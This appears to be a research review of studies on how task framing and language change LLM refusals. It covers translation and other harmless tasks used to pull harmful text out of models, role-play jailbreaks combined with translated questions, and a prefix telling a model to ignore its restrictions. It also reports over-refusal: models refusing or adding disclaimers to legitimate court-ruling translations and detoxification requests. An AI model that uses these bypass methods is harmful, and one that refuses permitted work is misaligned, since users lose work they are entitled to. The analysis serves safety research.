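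The researchers then paired each passage with each of nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, sent all 12,213 combinations to each model, and ran the Moderation API on the replies. The table shows the share of replies that the API labelled harmful, averaged over the nine models.

| Task | What the model had to write | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The passage in traditional Chinese | 0.512 |
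| Summary | A detailed summary in bullet points | 0.400 |
| Explanation | An explanation with examples | 0.352 |
| Story | A story based on the passage | 0.325 |
| Polishing | An improved version of the passage | 0.319 |
| Extension | A longer, more complete version | 0.268 |
| Dissemination | Advice on spreading the content to the public | 0.145 |
| Style writing | Posts about an invented ethnic group in the passage's style | 0.095 |
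| Topic writing | Posts about the same group on the passage's topic | 0.071 |

The models differed even more than the tasks. An average passage drew harmful replies on 0.178 of the nine tasks from Llama 3 and on 3.942 from Qwen3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly worse than Qwen3, at 4.035, and Gemini-3-Pro was at 3.498. GPT-5.2, at 3.195, did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.905, although it is 20 months newer. On translation alone, Qwen3's rate was 0.956 and Gemini-3-Pro's was 0.614. (The paper's text gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.796 as the highest translation rate, which doesn't match its table.)

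Results also varied with the kind of harm. Passages with graphic violence drew harmful replies on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with only 0.9 for hateful passages. The classifier's category for graphic violence covers any text that depicts death or injury in graphic detail, so a scene from a war novel could belong in it. None of the ten categories is about weapons, and the only one that mentions instructions concerns self-harm, although the paper opens with the example of translating instructions for a nuclear bomb. The results are therefore better evidence about offensive and disturbing text than about dangerous know-how.

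### The result as evidence for competing objectives

The rates in the table count harmful replies, and a harmless reply isn't necessarily a refusal. A faithful translation of a harmful passage is always harmful, but a summary can leave out the worst parts and a polished version can replace the slurs, so both can count as harmless without the model refusing anything. In a sample of replies, Chu and colleagues found some in which the model declined to translate the original and offered a more polite version instead. Translation could therefore have a much higher rate of harmful replies than polishing even if the models refused both equally often. A separate count of refusals would show whether they did.

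Translation was also the only task that changed the language, from English to traditional Chinese. Chinese has plenty of training text, so a gap in safety training is less likely than it would be for Zulu, but the experiment can't rule one out. The classifier also had to judge Chinese text for this task. It matched human labels on 81% of 600 sampled replies from all the tasks, but Chu and colleagues give no separate figure for the Chinese ones. If it misses more harm in Chinese than in English, the true rate for translation is higher than 0.512. Translating the passages into several languages, and polishing Chinese passages in Chinese, would help separate the effect of the task from that of the language.

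Even so, the other tasks show that models often process harmful text when the language stays the same. The summaries, explanations, stories and polished passages were all in English, and between 32% and 40% of them were harmful, depending on the task. Qwen3's harmful rate was 74.0% for summaries and 41.6% for polishing. Safety training that covers too few languages can't explain these replies. Competing objectives could explain them, and so could mismatched generalization, but only if safety training covers too few kinds of task.

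To show that a harmless task weakens refusals, we would also need to know how often the same models answer equally harmful direct questions. Chu and colleagues had suitable questions, the 500 that the uncensored model had answered, but they don't report asking the nine models these questions. If GPT-5.2 had refused nearly all of them but translated most of the answers, that would be good evidence that the task makes a difference. Without this baseline, we can't rule out that some of the harmful output came from models that would have answered the questions anyway.

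In one follow-up experiment, Chu and colleagues kept both the language and the goal fixed. Six models wrote posts about a fictional character, based on 94 hateful passages. One version of the prompt limited them to the passage, while the other also let them use their own knowledge. Limiting them to the passage raised the rate of harmful output by 32 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo, 23 on Vicuna, 13 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 on Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful either way. Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user. That may be right, but the rate could also have risen because a model limited to a hateful passage has little else to write about.

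They suggest that the problem comes from a lack of training examples. They read 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic released for safety training, and found nothing that resembled a translation task. This favours mismatched generalization in the wider sense that includes kinds of task, because a model that has seen no refusals to translate has not been taught to refuse such requests. But the sample can't show that the collection contains no such examples. If 0.6% of the entries were translation tasks, a random sample of 500 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The collection also may not resemble the training data of the nine models, since none of them comes from Anthropic.

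Llama 3, as Meta trained it, rarely produced harmful output on these tasks, which supports the same conclusion. If the training objective creates a conflict between following instructions and refusing, as Wei and colleagues argue, that conflict can evidently be weak enough that the model refuses most of the time. Chu and colleagues didn't test whether Llama 3 also refuses harmless translations, so we don't know how much this caution hinders its users.

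### Telling the model to check the text first

In another follow-up, Chu and colleagues asked the same six models to translate the 94 hateful passages, using three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the second also told the model not to check whether the text was safe, and the third told it to check first. People labelled the replies, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those in the main experiment.

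GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 passages when the prompt contained only the task. Telling it to check for harm first reduced this to 26, and the other five models each produced at most four harmful translations. Each model acted on its own verdict in more than 93.5% of cases, refusing text it had judged harmful and translating text it had judged acceptable. Chu and colleagues infer that the models can recognise harmful text but don't always use this ability, which makes them "unwitting accomplices".

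Like several earlier experiments, this one changed more than one thing in the prompt. The version with the safety check also told the model to think step by step, and extra reasoning might reduce harmful translations by itself. A control instruction, such as one to check the passage's spelling step by step, would show how large that effect is. The researchers also didn't test the safety check on harmless passages. They say that over-refusal doesn't occur in their study because every passage is severely harmful, but a developer adding the check to a real translation service would need to know how many harmless texts it blocks.

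An instruction to check the text also lets the model decline without disobeying the user. We would therefore expect the improvement whether the model had failed to refuse because of competing objectives or because of a lack of awareness.

The instruction not to check is more informative. If the models normally detected the harm and the translation task narrowly outweighed it, telling them to ignore safety should have produced many more harmful translations. This happened only with GPT-4 Turbo, which produced 22 more. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't get any worse, and the rates for the other four models barely changed. Those four seem more likely either not to have been checking for harm or to have refused firmly enough to withstand the instruction.

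Refusals also depended on how much of the text was harmful. With inputs of about 1,000 tokens, four of the six models had a harmful rate 29 to 49 percentage points higher when a tenth of the text was hateful than when all of it was. Chu and colleagues treat this as a way for attackers to get past a model's safeguards, and it could be one. But a news report that quotes a hateful post is also mostly harmless text, and most people would want a model to translate it.

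A developer can also screen requests with a separate classifier before they reach the model. Chu and colleagues tested four, and when the input was purely hateful, at most 5.3% of passages got through and produced a harmful translation. Three of the four, all versions of Meta's Llama Guard, did much worse when the researchers surrounded each passage with ordinary news text. With the fourth, OpenAI's Moderation API, the rate stayed at or below 5.3%, and it was about 1% when the API read the input in pieces of up to 300 words. This result is partly circular because the researchers had used the same API to select the passages.

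### Whether completing the translation is a failure

In all these results, a harmful translation counts as a failure. Chu and colleagues compare models with professional translators, who they say must refuse harmful material. They base this comparison on the *Code of Ethics* of IAPTI, an international association of translators and interpreters.

The code bars members from practices that could encourage others to act against the public interest, the law or the profession. It doesn't mention refusing a text, so the duty to refuse is Chu and colleagues' interpretation, though a reasonable one for something like a bomb manual. They also expect a conscientious person to stop work and report the material, but the code requires members to keep clients' material confidential unless circumstances beyond their control make disclosure unavoidable, which makes reporting hard to justify.

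Other codes put more emphasis on accuracy. The first duty listed in the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) is to convey meaning "faithfully, accurately, and impartially". The association's later *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) begins instead with honesty, integrity and avoiding conduct that brings the profession into disrepute. The Finnish association SKTL tells interpreters to leave nothing out and to keep their own opinions from affecting their work. These duties of accuracy mostly concern how to do a job the translator has accepted, so a translator could follow them all and still turn down a hateful text.

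*The Ethics of Non-Translation* advises translators to decline any text that offends their conscience, such as a speech by a public figure known for contemptible remarks about minorities. *How ethical are codes of ethics?* questions whether translators' codes of ethics are a good guide at all, and its subtitle refers to "illusions of neutrality" that help to sell translations. The profession therefore doesn't offer one clear standard for models to meet. The comparison between translators and models is also limited because a client whose translator declines a job can go to another translator, while a widely used model's refusal affects everyone who relies on it, including people with good reasons to ask.

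Chu and colleagues also mention legal risk. An American court convicted a man named Mehanna of providing material support to Al Qaeda that included translating radical books and videos into English. The offence was helping a terrorist group, so the case doesn't imply that a historian who translates the same books has done anything wrong.

Most of OpenAI's published rules, by contrast, allow a model to translate harmful text that the user supplies. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec applies this permission to both restricted and sensitive text, and also lets the model paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format the text, or correct its grammar. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to buy it. The model should reply with the German sentence, and a refusal counts as a violation.

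The permission has several limits:

- The user has to supply the text itself, because a title or a link isn't enough.
- The model may not fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions for doing harm.
- A good purpose, such as research, doesn't entitle the user to new harmful material.
- The permission covers information only, so a model may not carry out a forbidden action because someone calls it a translation.
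- Other rules still apply, including one that tells the model to refuse when a user reveals an illegal intention.

OpenAI doesn't list hateful text among its examples of restricted or sensitive content, but it mentions content moderation as a legitimate use, and moderators regularly handle hateful text. Courts also need translations of disturbing material, and Wuhrmann and colleagues test this use.

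Chu and colleagues took their categories of harm from OpenAI's classifier and usage policy, but OpenAI's rules allow the task on which models did worst. Of the nine tasks, the rules clearly allow translating and summarising, and they allow polishing as long as the model doesn't improve dangerous details. They don't allow a model to extend a harmful passage or suggest new ways to spread it. By this standard, the most serious results are for tasks lower in the table. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply for 35% of the passages it was asked to extend.

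Some of the apparent decline in safety from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 may also be the newer model doing what OpenAI wants. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and an earlier edition of the Model Spec, from February 2025, already allowed models to transform restricted content, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule can't explain all of the decline, because the harmful rate also rose on tasks that it doesn't allow, from 0.120 to 0.354 for extending a passage and from 0.051 to 0.179 for advice on spreading it.

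The disagreement depends largely on who might be harmed and how. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the text is convincing if the user can read the original. Someone with a manual in a language they can't read needs a translation to understand it, but OpenAI adds that many simpler tools could provide one. Chu and colleagues worry about other people. In their example, a model translates an English text about ways to bully people, and the French translation harms people in French-speaking communities even though the user already had the English.

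A moderator and a propagandist can send the same text with the same request, and the model often lacks the context to tell them apart. OpenAI acknowledges this and relies on other measures to deal with misuse, such as monitoring accounts and blocking certain requests. Chu and colleagues would have the model refuse, which would stop moderators as well as propagandists.

### Refusing to make hate speech less harmful

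Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied the opposite error. They asked nine models to detoxify hate speech, which means rewriting it without the abuse while keeping its meaning. They define the set of false refusals, F, as

$$F=\{x \mid g(x)=0 \ \text{and}\ r(M(x))=1\}$$

Here x is the prompt, and g(x) is 1 if the instruction itself is unacceptable and 0 if it is harmless. M(x) is the model's reply, and r is 1 if that reply is a refusal. The definition doesn't depend on the toxicity of the supplied text. If we applied the same test to translation, refusing to translate any of Chu and colleagues' passages would also be an error. The case for calling a refusal an error is stronger with detoxification, because the reply should be less harmful than the text the user already has.

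Im and colleagues used three English collections of hateful and offensive posts. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These rates include replies that rewrite the post but add moral advice, so some of the "refusals" completed the task. Another language model, Phi-4, judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample of 200.

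Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. It translated all 94 of Chu and colleagues' hateful passages, but in the other study it refused or moralised on 19.4% of the posts in one of the English collections when asked to make them less offensive. The texts and the scoring differ, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the gap suggests that not every harmless instruction can outweigh refusal. The word "detoxify" may mark the text as toxic, and so act like an instruction to check for safety. If so, the wording of a harmless task can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

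The models refused posts about some groups more often than others. Im and colleagues divided each group's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means that the models refused posts about that group at a higher rate than posts overall. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, but swear words had less influence.

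Im and colleagues then tested five of the models on posts in Spanish, German, French, Korean and Chinese. Refusal rates were highest for Spanish, at more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and lowest for Chinese, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. The posts came from a different collection in each language, as the researchers point out, so the models may have refused the Spanish posts more often because of their content. The researchers think the Chinese rates are low because the models fail to detect toxicity in Chinese, not because they are better at detoxifying it. If models are also worse at detecting harm in the Chinese they write, this could have increased Chu and colleagues' translation rate.

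A further test compared the same posts in English and Chinese. The researchers used a dedicated translation model to translate one of the English collections into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify the Chinese versions, and translated the results back into English. The rate of false refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. GPT-4o mini did none of the translating, so a translation instruction can't have caused the drop. The test also supports OpenAI's point about other tools, since the translation model evidently translated most of the hateful posts.

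But machine translation, rather than Chinese itself, may have caused the drop. It can soften an insult or lose it altogether, which would leave GPT-4o mini with less to refuse. Im and colleagues checked the translations with standard similarity scores, which suggest that the meaning was roughly preserved, but such scores can be high even when a slur is missing. The researchers could test this by translating the posts into Chinese and back into English before asking GPT-4o mini to detoxify them. If it still refused about 12% of them, Chinese would be the likely cause, but if it refused about 1%, the translation had probably removed whatever triggered the refusals.

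## An experiment on court rulings that varies the task and each language

In the experiments on hateful text, the task and the language often changed together. Wuhrmann and colleagues vary them separately in TF-RefusalBench (June 2026), a set of 5,200 prompts about rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (Tribunal fédéral in French). The court's staff use language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries in Switzerland's official languages. Criminal rulings can describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse the work or add a disclaimer.

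### One paragraph in four languages

The researchers collected more than 15,000 criminal rulings and kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contain at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. This left 648 paragraphs. Three language models compared them in pairs to rank them by severity, and the 100 most severe became the test set. Of these, 89 concern sexual offences or offences against minors, and 11 concern physical violence. The researchers stopped at 100 partly because refusals and disclaimers became rare below that point. The refusal rates therefore apply to unusually difficult material, not to the court's typical workload.

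Of the 100 paragraphs, 71 were originally in German and 29 in French. The researchers wanted each one in German, French, Italian and English, for a total of 400 versions. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of the paragraphs, so the researchers used Grok-4.3, which has weaker safeguards.

Suppose one of the German paragraphs describes an assault, and a clerk asks in German for a French translation. The other rows of the table each change one language.

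| Request | Paragraph | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | German | German | French |
| The same, with a different instruction language | German | French | French |
| The same, with a different output language | German | German | Italian |
| A request in French about the Italian version | Italian | French | French |

The last row differs from the second only in the language of the paragraph. Comparing such pairs across all 100 paragraphs shows the effect of each language while the events described stay the same.

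Each version can be translated into three other languages, with the instruction in either the language of the paragraph or that of the output, so it has six translation prompts. It has seven summary prompts, because a summary can also stay in the original language. The 400 versions therefore give 5,200 prompts in total. The researchers ran every prompt three times on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote and agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal.

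### Translations and summaries

The table gives the share of replies, in percent, that were refusals or contained a disclaimer.

| Model | Refused to translate | Refused to summarise | Disclaimer on translation | Disclaimer on summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 8.2 |
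| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only Llama and GPT-OSS refused often enough to compare the tasks, and both refused translations less than summaries. Llama's difference is under one percentage point. GPT-OSS refused summaries about twice as often. (Wuhrmann and colleagues write that the models that add disclaimers do so far more often on translations, but Apertus did so slightly less often.)

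This partly fills a gap in Chu and colleagues' results. They counted harmful replies to the two tasks, whereas the judges here counted refusals.

The two sets of prompts don't match exactly, since one summary in seven keeps the original language and no translation does. This difference is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's result. If the model had refused 7.0% of the other summaries, the same rate as for translations, it would have had to refuse about 61% of the same-language summaries to reach its overall summary refusal rate of 14.7%.

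It's less clear why translation should have an advantage. Competing objectives predicts that a harmless task will weaken refusals, but both tasks are harmless and a refusal leaves both undone. A model may have had more practice at translating without refusing. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) translates toxic text so that an English classifier can screen it. Llama 3 refused to translate some of the text, and a model fine-tuned for translation refused less often in every language. That fits the idea that practice at a task makes a model less likely to refuse it, although fine-tuning might also have weakened refusals in general.

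### The language of the output

For translations, the refusal rates in percent were as follows.

| Model and language varied | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, output | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama, paragraph | 8.8 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama, instruction | 5.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-OSS, output | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS, paragraph | 7.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
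| GPT-OSS, instruction | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Llama's odds of refusing were about eight times higher when it had to write French than when it had to write German. GPT-OSS varied much less, refusing most for Italian output and least for English. Disclaimers also varied with the output language. Gemma added one to 41.2% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 24% of those into the other languages. Apertus also added them most often in English.

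Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to uneven safety training, with each developer covering some languages more than others. Under the simplest version of mismatched generalization, we'd expect the most refusals in English, which probably has the most refusal training, but GPT-OSS refused least when writing English. Better training might also teach a model to recognise legitimate requests, which would lower refusals of court work in the languages it covers best. Both explanations remain guesses without the developers' training data.

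In an earlier case, the result also depended on the direction of translation. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 on a standard collection of sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of them and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. An English sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. Since the English was identical, the processing of the source text can't fully explain the difference.

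Part of the variation in refusal rates by paragraph language in TF-RefusalBench comes from the benchmark's design. Llama refused most often when the output language was French. French paragraphs are never paired with French output, while German paragraphs are a third of the time. If only the output language mattered, the average refusal rates would be 7.9% for German paragraphs, 4.0% for French, 7.0% for Italian and 6.7% for English. The actual rates for German, French and English are within about 1.5 points of these, but the rate for Italian is lower, at 4.6%.

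GPT-OSS, by contrast, refused 10.7% of translations from English, more than the 7.9% that the output language alone would predict. A model that recognises disturbing content best in English would behave this way.

### The language of the instruction

Writing the instruction in the language of the paragraph instead of the output raised refusals by both models. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider this effect the closest to causal. Over both tasks, the odds ratio was about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If a model refuses 5% of requests when the instruction is in the output language, those ratios correspond to about 8% and 12% when it is in the paragraph's language.

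The comparison holds the paragraph and the output language fixed, so neither the severity of the text nor the quality of Grok's translation can produce the difference. Each of the four languages also appears equally often on both sides, so the difference can't arise because, say, English instructions generally lead to more refusals. Disclaimers followed the same pattern except with Apertus, where they became slightly less common.

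The effect has at least two possible explanations. One is that an instruction in the output language pulls the model towards the task. When a clerk asks in French for a French translation, the exchange is already in French, and the most natural continuation may be the translation. If she asks in German, the model has to address her in German and translate into French, so it can easily give an ordinary refusal in German. This explanation is close to the competing-objectives account, because the form of a harmless instruction determines how strongly it competes with refusal.

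Alternatively, an instruction in the paragraph's language may help the model to recognise the content. When both are in German, the model doesn't have to handle a French request alongside a German description of an assault. The model may also find it harder to tell where the clerk's words end and the ruling begins, and so react to the ruling as though she had written it. On this explanation, the instruction's language changes how the model reacts to the text but not how strongly the task inclines it to comply.

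TF-RefusalBench can't distinguish these two explanations because its instructions are always in the language of either the paragraph or the output. A request in Italian to translate the German paragraph into French would separate them, though it is sensible to leave such requests out of a test of court work. An Italian instruction should produce about as many refusals as a German one if the pull of the output language explains the effect, and about as few as a French one if recognition does.

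The averages in the table also show that the effect isn't uniform. Half of Llama's translation prompts with a French instruction start from a French paragraph, and the other half ask for French output. Llama refused 5.4% of all translations from French. Even if every one of those refusals followed a French instruction, the rate for that half would be 10.8%. For the overall rate with French instructions to reach 11.9%, the rate for the half with French output must then be at least

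$$2\times 11.9\%-10.8\%=13.0\%$$

Llama refused 13.6% of all translations into French, so the rate with the instruction in the paragraph's language can't have been above 14.2%. Moving the instruction into the paragraph's language therefore raised these refusals by about one point at most, and may well have lowered them. French seems to make Llama refuse more often wherever it appears in the request or the reply, and this can cancel the general effect.

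Zhou and colleagues partially tested the recognition account by translating either the harmful subject of a request or the instruction saying what to produce. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating the subject lowered refusals by an average of 8.3 points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish. On DeepSeek, it lowered them by 6.3 points for Spanish and had no clear effect for Chinese. Translating the instruction lowered refusals by at most 2.3 points on either model, too little to distinguish from zero. The subject's language mattered more, but the subject was also longer, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese against 6.1 for the instruction. When they compared the two translations directly, one part at a time, none of the four differences on these models remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

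The same data can show whether matching the language of the request to that of its subject matters. If a model recognises harm more easily when the two match, it should refuse the matched versions more often than the separate effects of the two languages predict. Of the eight tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, only DeepSeek with Spanish showed this after correction, with 4.7 points more refusals than expected. This is weak support at best, and the tests used direct harmful requests with no text to transform.

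The language of standing instructions can matter too. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and tool descriptions out of English and changed nothing else, four closed-weight models became 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more likely to fetch a web page for a harmful request. They measured whether the models decided to fetch the page, not whether they refused to write an answer, but the prompt contained no new task that could explain the change.

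### How much is chance

The same prompt didn't always get the same response. Counting refusals and disclaimers together, Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation to chance. Across all five models, 81.1% of prompt-model combinations produced no refusal or disclaimer in any of the three runs, 8.2% produced one in a single run, 4.7% in two runs and 6.0% in all three.

These counts reproduce the 27%. The average rate is 0.119, so the total variance is 0.119 × 0.881. Runs of the same prompt differ from each other only in the 12.9% of combinations that reacted once or twice, and the variance within each of those is 2/9:

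$$\frac{0.129\times\frac{2}{9}}{0.119\times 0.881}\approx 0.27$$

This estimate of the share due to chance is probably too low, because three runs always lie closer to their own average than to the prompt's true rate, which is unknown. The usual correction multiplies the variance within each prompt by 3/2, which raises the share to about 41%. The language effects can still be detected despite this much noise because they rest on hundreds of prompts with three runs each. But a clerk can infer very little from one refusal about whether the model will refuse again.

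### What court rulings leave open

TF-RefusalBench doesn't include direct harmful questions on the same subjects. Llama completed most translations of very severe material, but we don't know how often it would have answered a direct request for equally severe content. In a separate test, Llama gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the direct requests in HarmBench. Those requests are for quite different things, such as help with hacking, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of a translation instruction.

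Three quarters of the paragraphs are machine translations. The researchers checked a sample, but even in a good translation, a word can be more brutal in German than in Italian. Comparisons between paragraph languages are therefore the least reliable. All four languages also have plenty of training text, so we can't infer from the results how an instruction to write in Zulu or Igbo would work.

A larger problem in applying these results to jailbreaks is that the material is legitimate. A court clerk plainly needs to read the case, whereas people disagree about whether a model should translate a hateful leaflet. Any refusal here is therefore an over-refusal, and a language that lowers refusals improves the model. Competing objectives could still operate in the same way, with an instruction working against the model's tendency to refuse. However, that tendency may be much weaker for a court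 ruling than for a bomb manual, and an effect that changes a borderline decision might not change a firm one. Zhou and colleagues tested 50 harmless requests alongside their harmful ones and found no clear difference between translating one part and translating the other. Their estimates ranged from −8 to +6 points, so the sample was too small to show whether harmless and harmful requests respond alike.

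### Telling the model about the court

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama's refusals by adding a system prompt. The shortest version, a single sentence telling the model that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, roughly halved the refusal rate. A longer version, which described the work, warned that documents might contain disturbing material, and explicitly permitted the model to reproduce it, mostly removed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals.

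The halving may be partly an effect of how the researchers chose the prompts. To save time, they used 500, half of which Llama had previously refused or answered with a disclaimer, and ran each system prompt once. Llama would have answered some of that half without a refusal or disclaimer on a second try, even with nothing changed, as with the refused questions that Puttaparthi and colleagues reused. In the counts above, a prompt that produced a refusal or disclaimer on one run did so on another only about 64% of the time. The comparison is fair if the researchers reran the baseline, but they don't say whether they did. They call for a larger analysis to confirm the effects.

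In October 2026, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reported the opposite effect for a prefix that also mentions a supreme court. The prefix raised refusals on 1,000 harmless questions that look harmful and on the 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss judgments where Llama's results showed the need for a control instruction. Each cell gives the refusal rate in percent, first without the prefix and then with it.

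| Model and language | Questions | Court paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 7.3 → 13.2 | 18.8 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 16.8 → 46.9 | 12.5 → 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 16.5 → 53.3 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Apertus 8B, English | 5.6 → 12.2 | 1.4 → 3.9 |
| Apertus 8B, French | 1.4 → 25.1 | 1.1 → 19.3 |
| Apertus 8B, German | 1.9 → 3.5 | 0.8 → 2.5 |

In all three languages, a small version of Gemma 4 also refused more of the questions with the prefix than without it, but it refused almost none of the court paragraphs in either case. Qwen3 8B hardly refused anything.

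The paper concludes that the prefix has a much weaker effect in German than in French. That holds for Apertus, but Llama's results differ between the questions and the court paragraphs, so testing only one set would have been misleading about which language makes Llama most sensitive to the prefix. With the questions, German had the largest increase of the three languages, at 37 points, and English the smallest, at 6. With the court paragraphs, English had the largest, at 50, and German the smallest, at 3.

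Wuhrmann and colleagues mentioned the court in the system prompt and told the model its own role, whereas in the prefix study the user claims to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the prefix study, gives the full wording, in which the user also says that the case is official and asks for help with a legal analysis. That version used no system prompt, so the model had only the user's word for these claims.

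Such claims may make models refuse more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned an authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when their request sounded dangerous, so the researchers also reworded requests to remove the claim. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, but they appear to have reworded only requests that a model had refused, in which case the rate could only fall.

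Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust justifications because attackers often invent them. Neither explanation has direct evidence. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the second, since a prefix telling the model to ignore its restrictions raised its refusals of the English questions to 27.5%, even more than the supreme-court prefix did. Gemma's results fit less well, because the court prefix doubled its refusals of those questions but the prefix about restrictions didn't raise them.

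Either idea would also help explain why explicit permission worked less well than a one-sentence prompt in Wuhrmann and colleagues' test. The short prompt gives the model a task without suggesting that anything needs to be excused.

Other differences between the studies could matter as much. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, while the tested version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. One study asked for translations and summaries of the most severe paragraphs, while the other asked for answers to questions and key facts from more ordinary paragraphs. To find out which difference matters, a researcher could give both models the same paragraphs and test each of the two sentences about the court once in the system prompt and once in the user's message.

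## Whether a language change adds to an instruction that already produces compliance

If an instruction and a change of language weaken refusals for separate reasons, a prompt that uses both should get more harmful answers than a prompt that uses only one. If they work for the same reason, changing the language should add little to an instruction that already produces compliance. Using both could also be less effective than using one alone, for instance if the model misunderstands the instruction in the new language.

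In most experiments that combine a language change with another instruction, that instruction is itself a jailbreak, such as a request to play a character. These experiments are therefore better evidence about competing objectives in general than about a plain request to answer in French.

### Role play added to translated questions

In 2023, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English questions into nine languages, three from each of their resource groups. They sent the questions to ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, both alone and with an English instruction to play an amoral character who never refuses or apologises. In Wei and colleagues' terms, this kind of instruction works through competing objectives. The table gives the percentage of replies that were unsafe.

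| Language of the question | ChatGPT, question alone | ChatGPT, with role play | GPT-4, question alone | GPT-4, with role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 72.06 | 0.95 | 28.25 |
| High-resource | 4.34 | 81.90 | 3.60 | 40.21 |
| Medium-resource | 11.32 | 81.48 | 4.13 | 37.14 |
| Low-resource | 14.92 | 79.37 | 10.16 | 44.76 |
| Average of the nine | 10.19 | 80.92 | 5.96 | 40.71 |

Without the malicious instruction, both models gave about three times as many unsafe answers in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. With it, ChatGPT's unsafe-answer rates for the three language groups were within three percentage points of each other. GPT-4's rates still ranged from 30% in Arabic to 52% in Javanese, but they no longer rose steadily as the amount of text in a language fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction largely determines the model's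 decision, so the language has little effect.

The rate for English remained below the average for the other languages, by 9 points on ChatGPT and 12 on GPT-4, and the paper concludes that translation makes the instruction more dangerous. But whether translation and role play reinforce each other depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or odds. The table below compares the rates for translated questions with role play to two predictions. One adds the separate effects in percentage points, and the other multiplies their odds ratios, which assumes that the interaction term d is zero.

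| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by adding percentage points | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Predicted by multiplying odds | 97.9% | 72.2% |
| Observed | 80.9% | 40.7% |

In percentage points, the combination increased unsafe answers about as much as predicted on ChatGPT and more than predicted on GPT-4. On the odds scale, the increase was far smaller than predicted for both models. Translation multiplied GPT-4's odds of an unsafe answer by 6.6 without the instruction and by only 1.7 with it. For ChatGPT the factors were 18 and 1.6. So d is negative for both models, although the English rates without role play are based on only two or three unsafe answers. If we treat all the questions as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4's d is about −2.5 to −0.2.

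The language of the replies may explain part of this. The role-play instruction is long and in English, so the models may have answered some of the translated questions in English. Fewer replies were irrelevant or unnatural with the instruction, and GPT-4's share of such replies in the low-resource languages fell from 6.4% to 0.7%. If the models did switch to English, the instruction removed some of the language change it was supposed to be combined with.

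The language also still mattered for individual questions, which the averages don't show. With role play, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 41% of the questions on average across languages, but 79% of the questions drew an unsafe answer in at least one language. If the instruction had made the language irrelevant, the same questions would have drawn unsafe answers in every language, and the two figures would be nearly equal. Deng and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so variation between runs probably explains only a little of the gap.

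### When there is no room for an increase

If a model already complies with an instruction almost every time, a change of language can't add much. This ceiling effect can make two separate causes look as though they overlap. Suppose a change of language always triples the odds of a harmful answer, whatever else is in the prompt. There is then no interaction on the odds scale, but the increase in the rate of harmful answers still depends on the starting rate.

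| Rate before the language change | Rate after it | Increase | Prompts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points | About 800 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points | About 55 |
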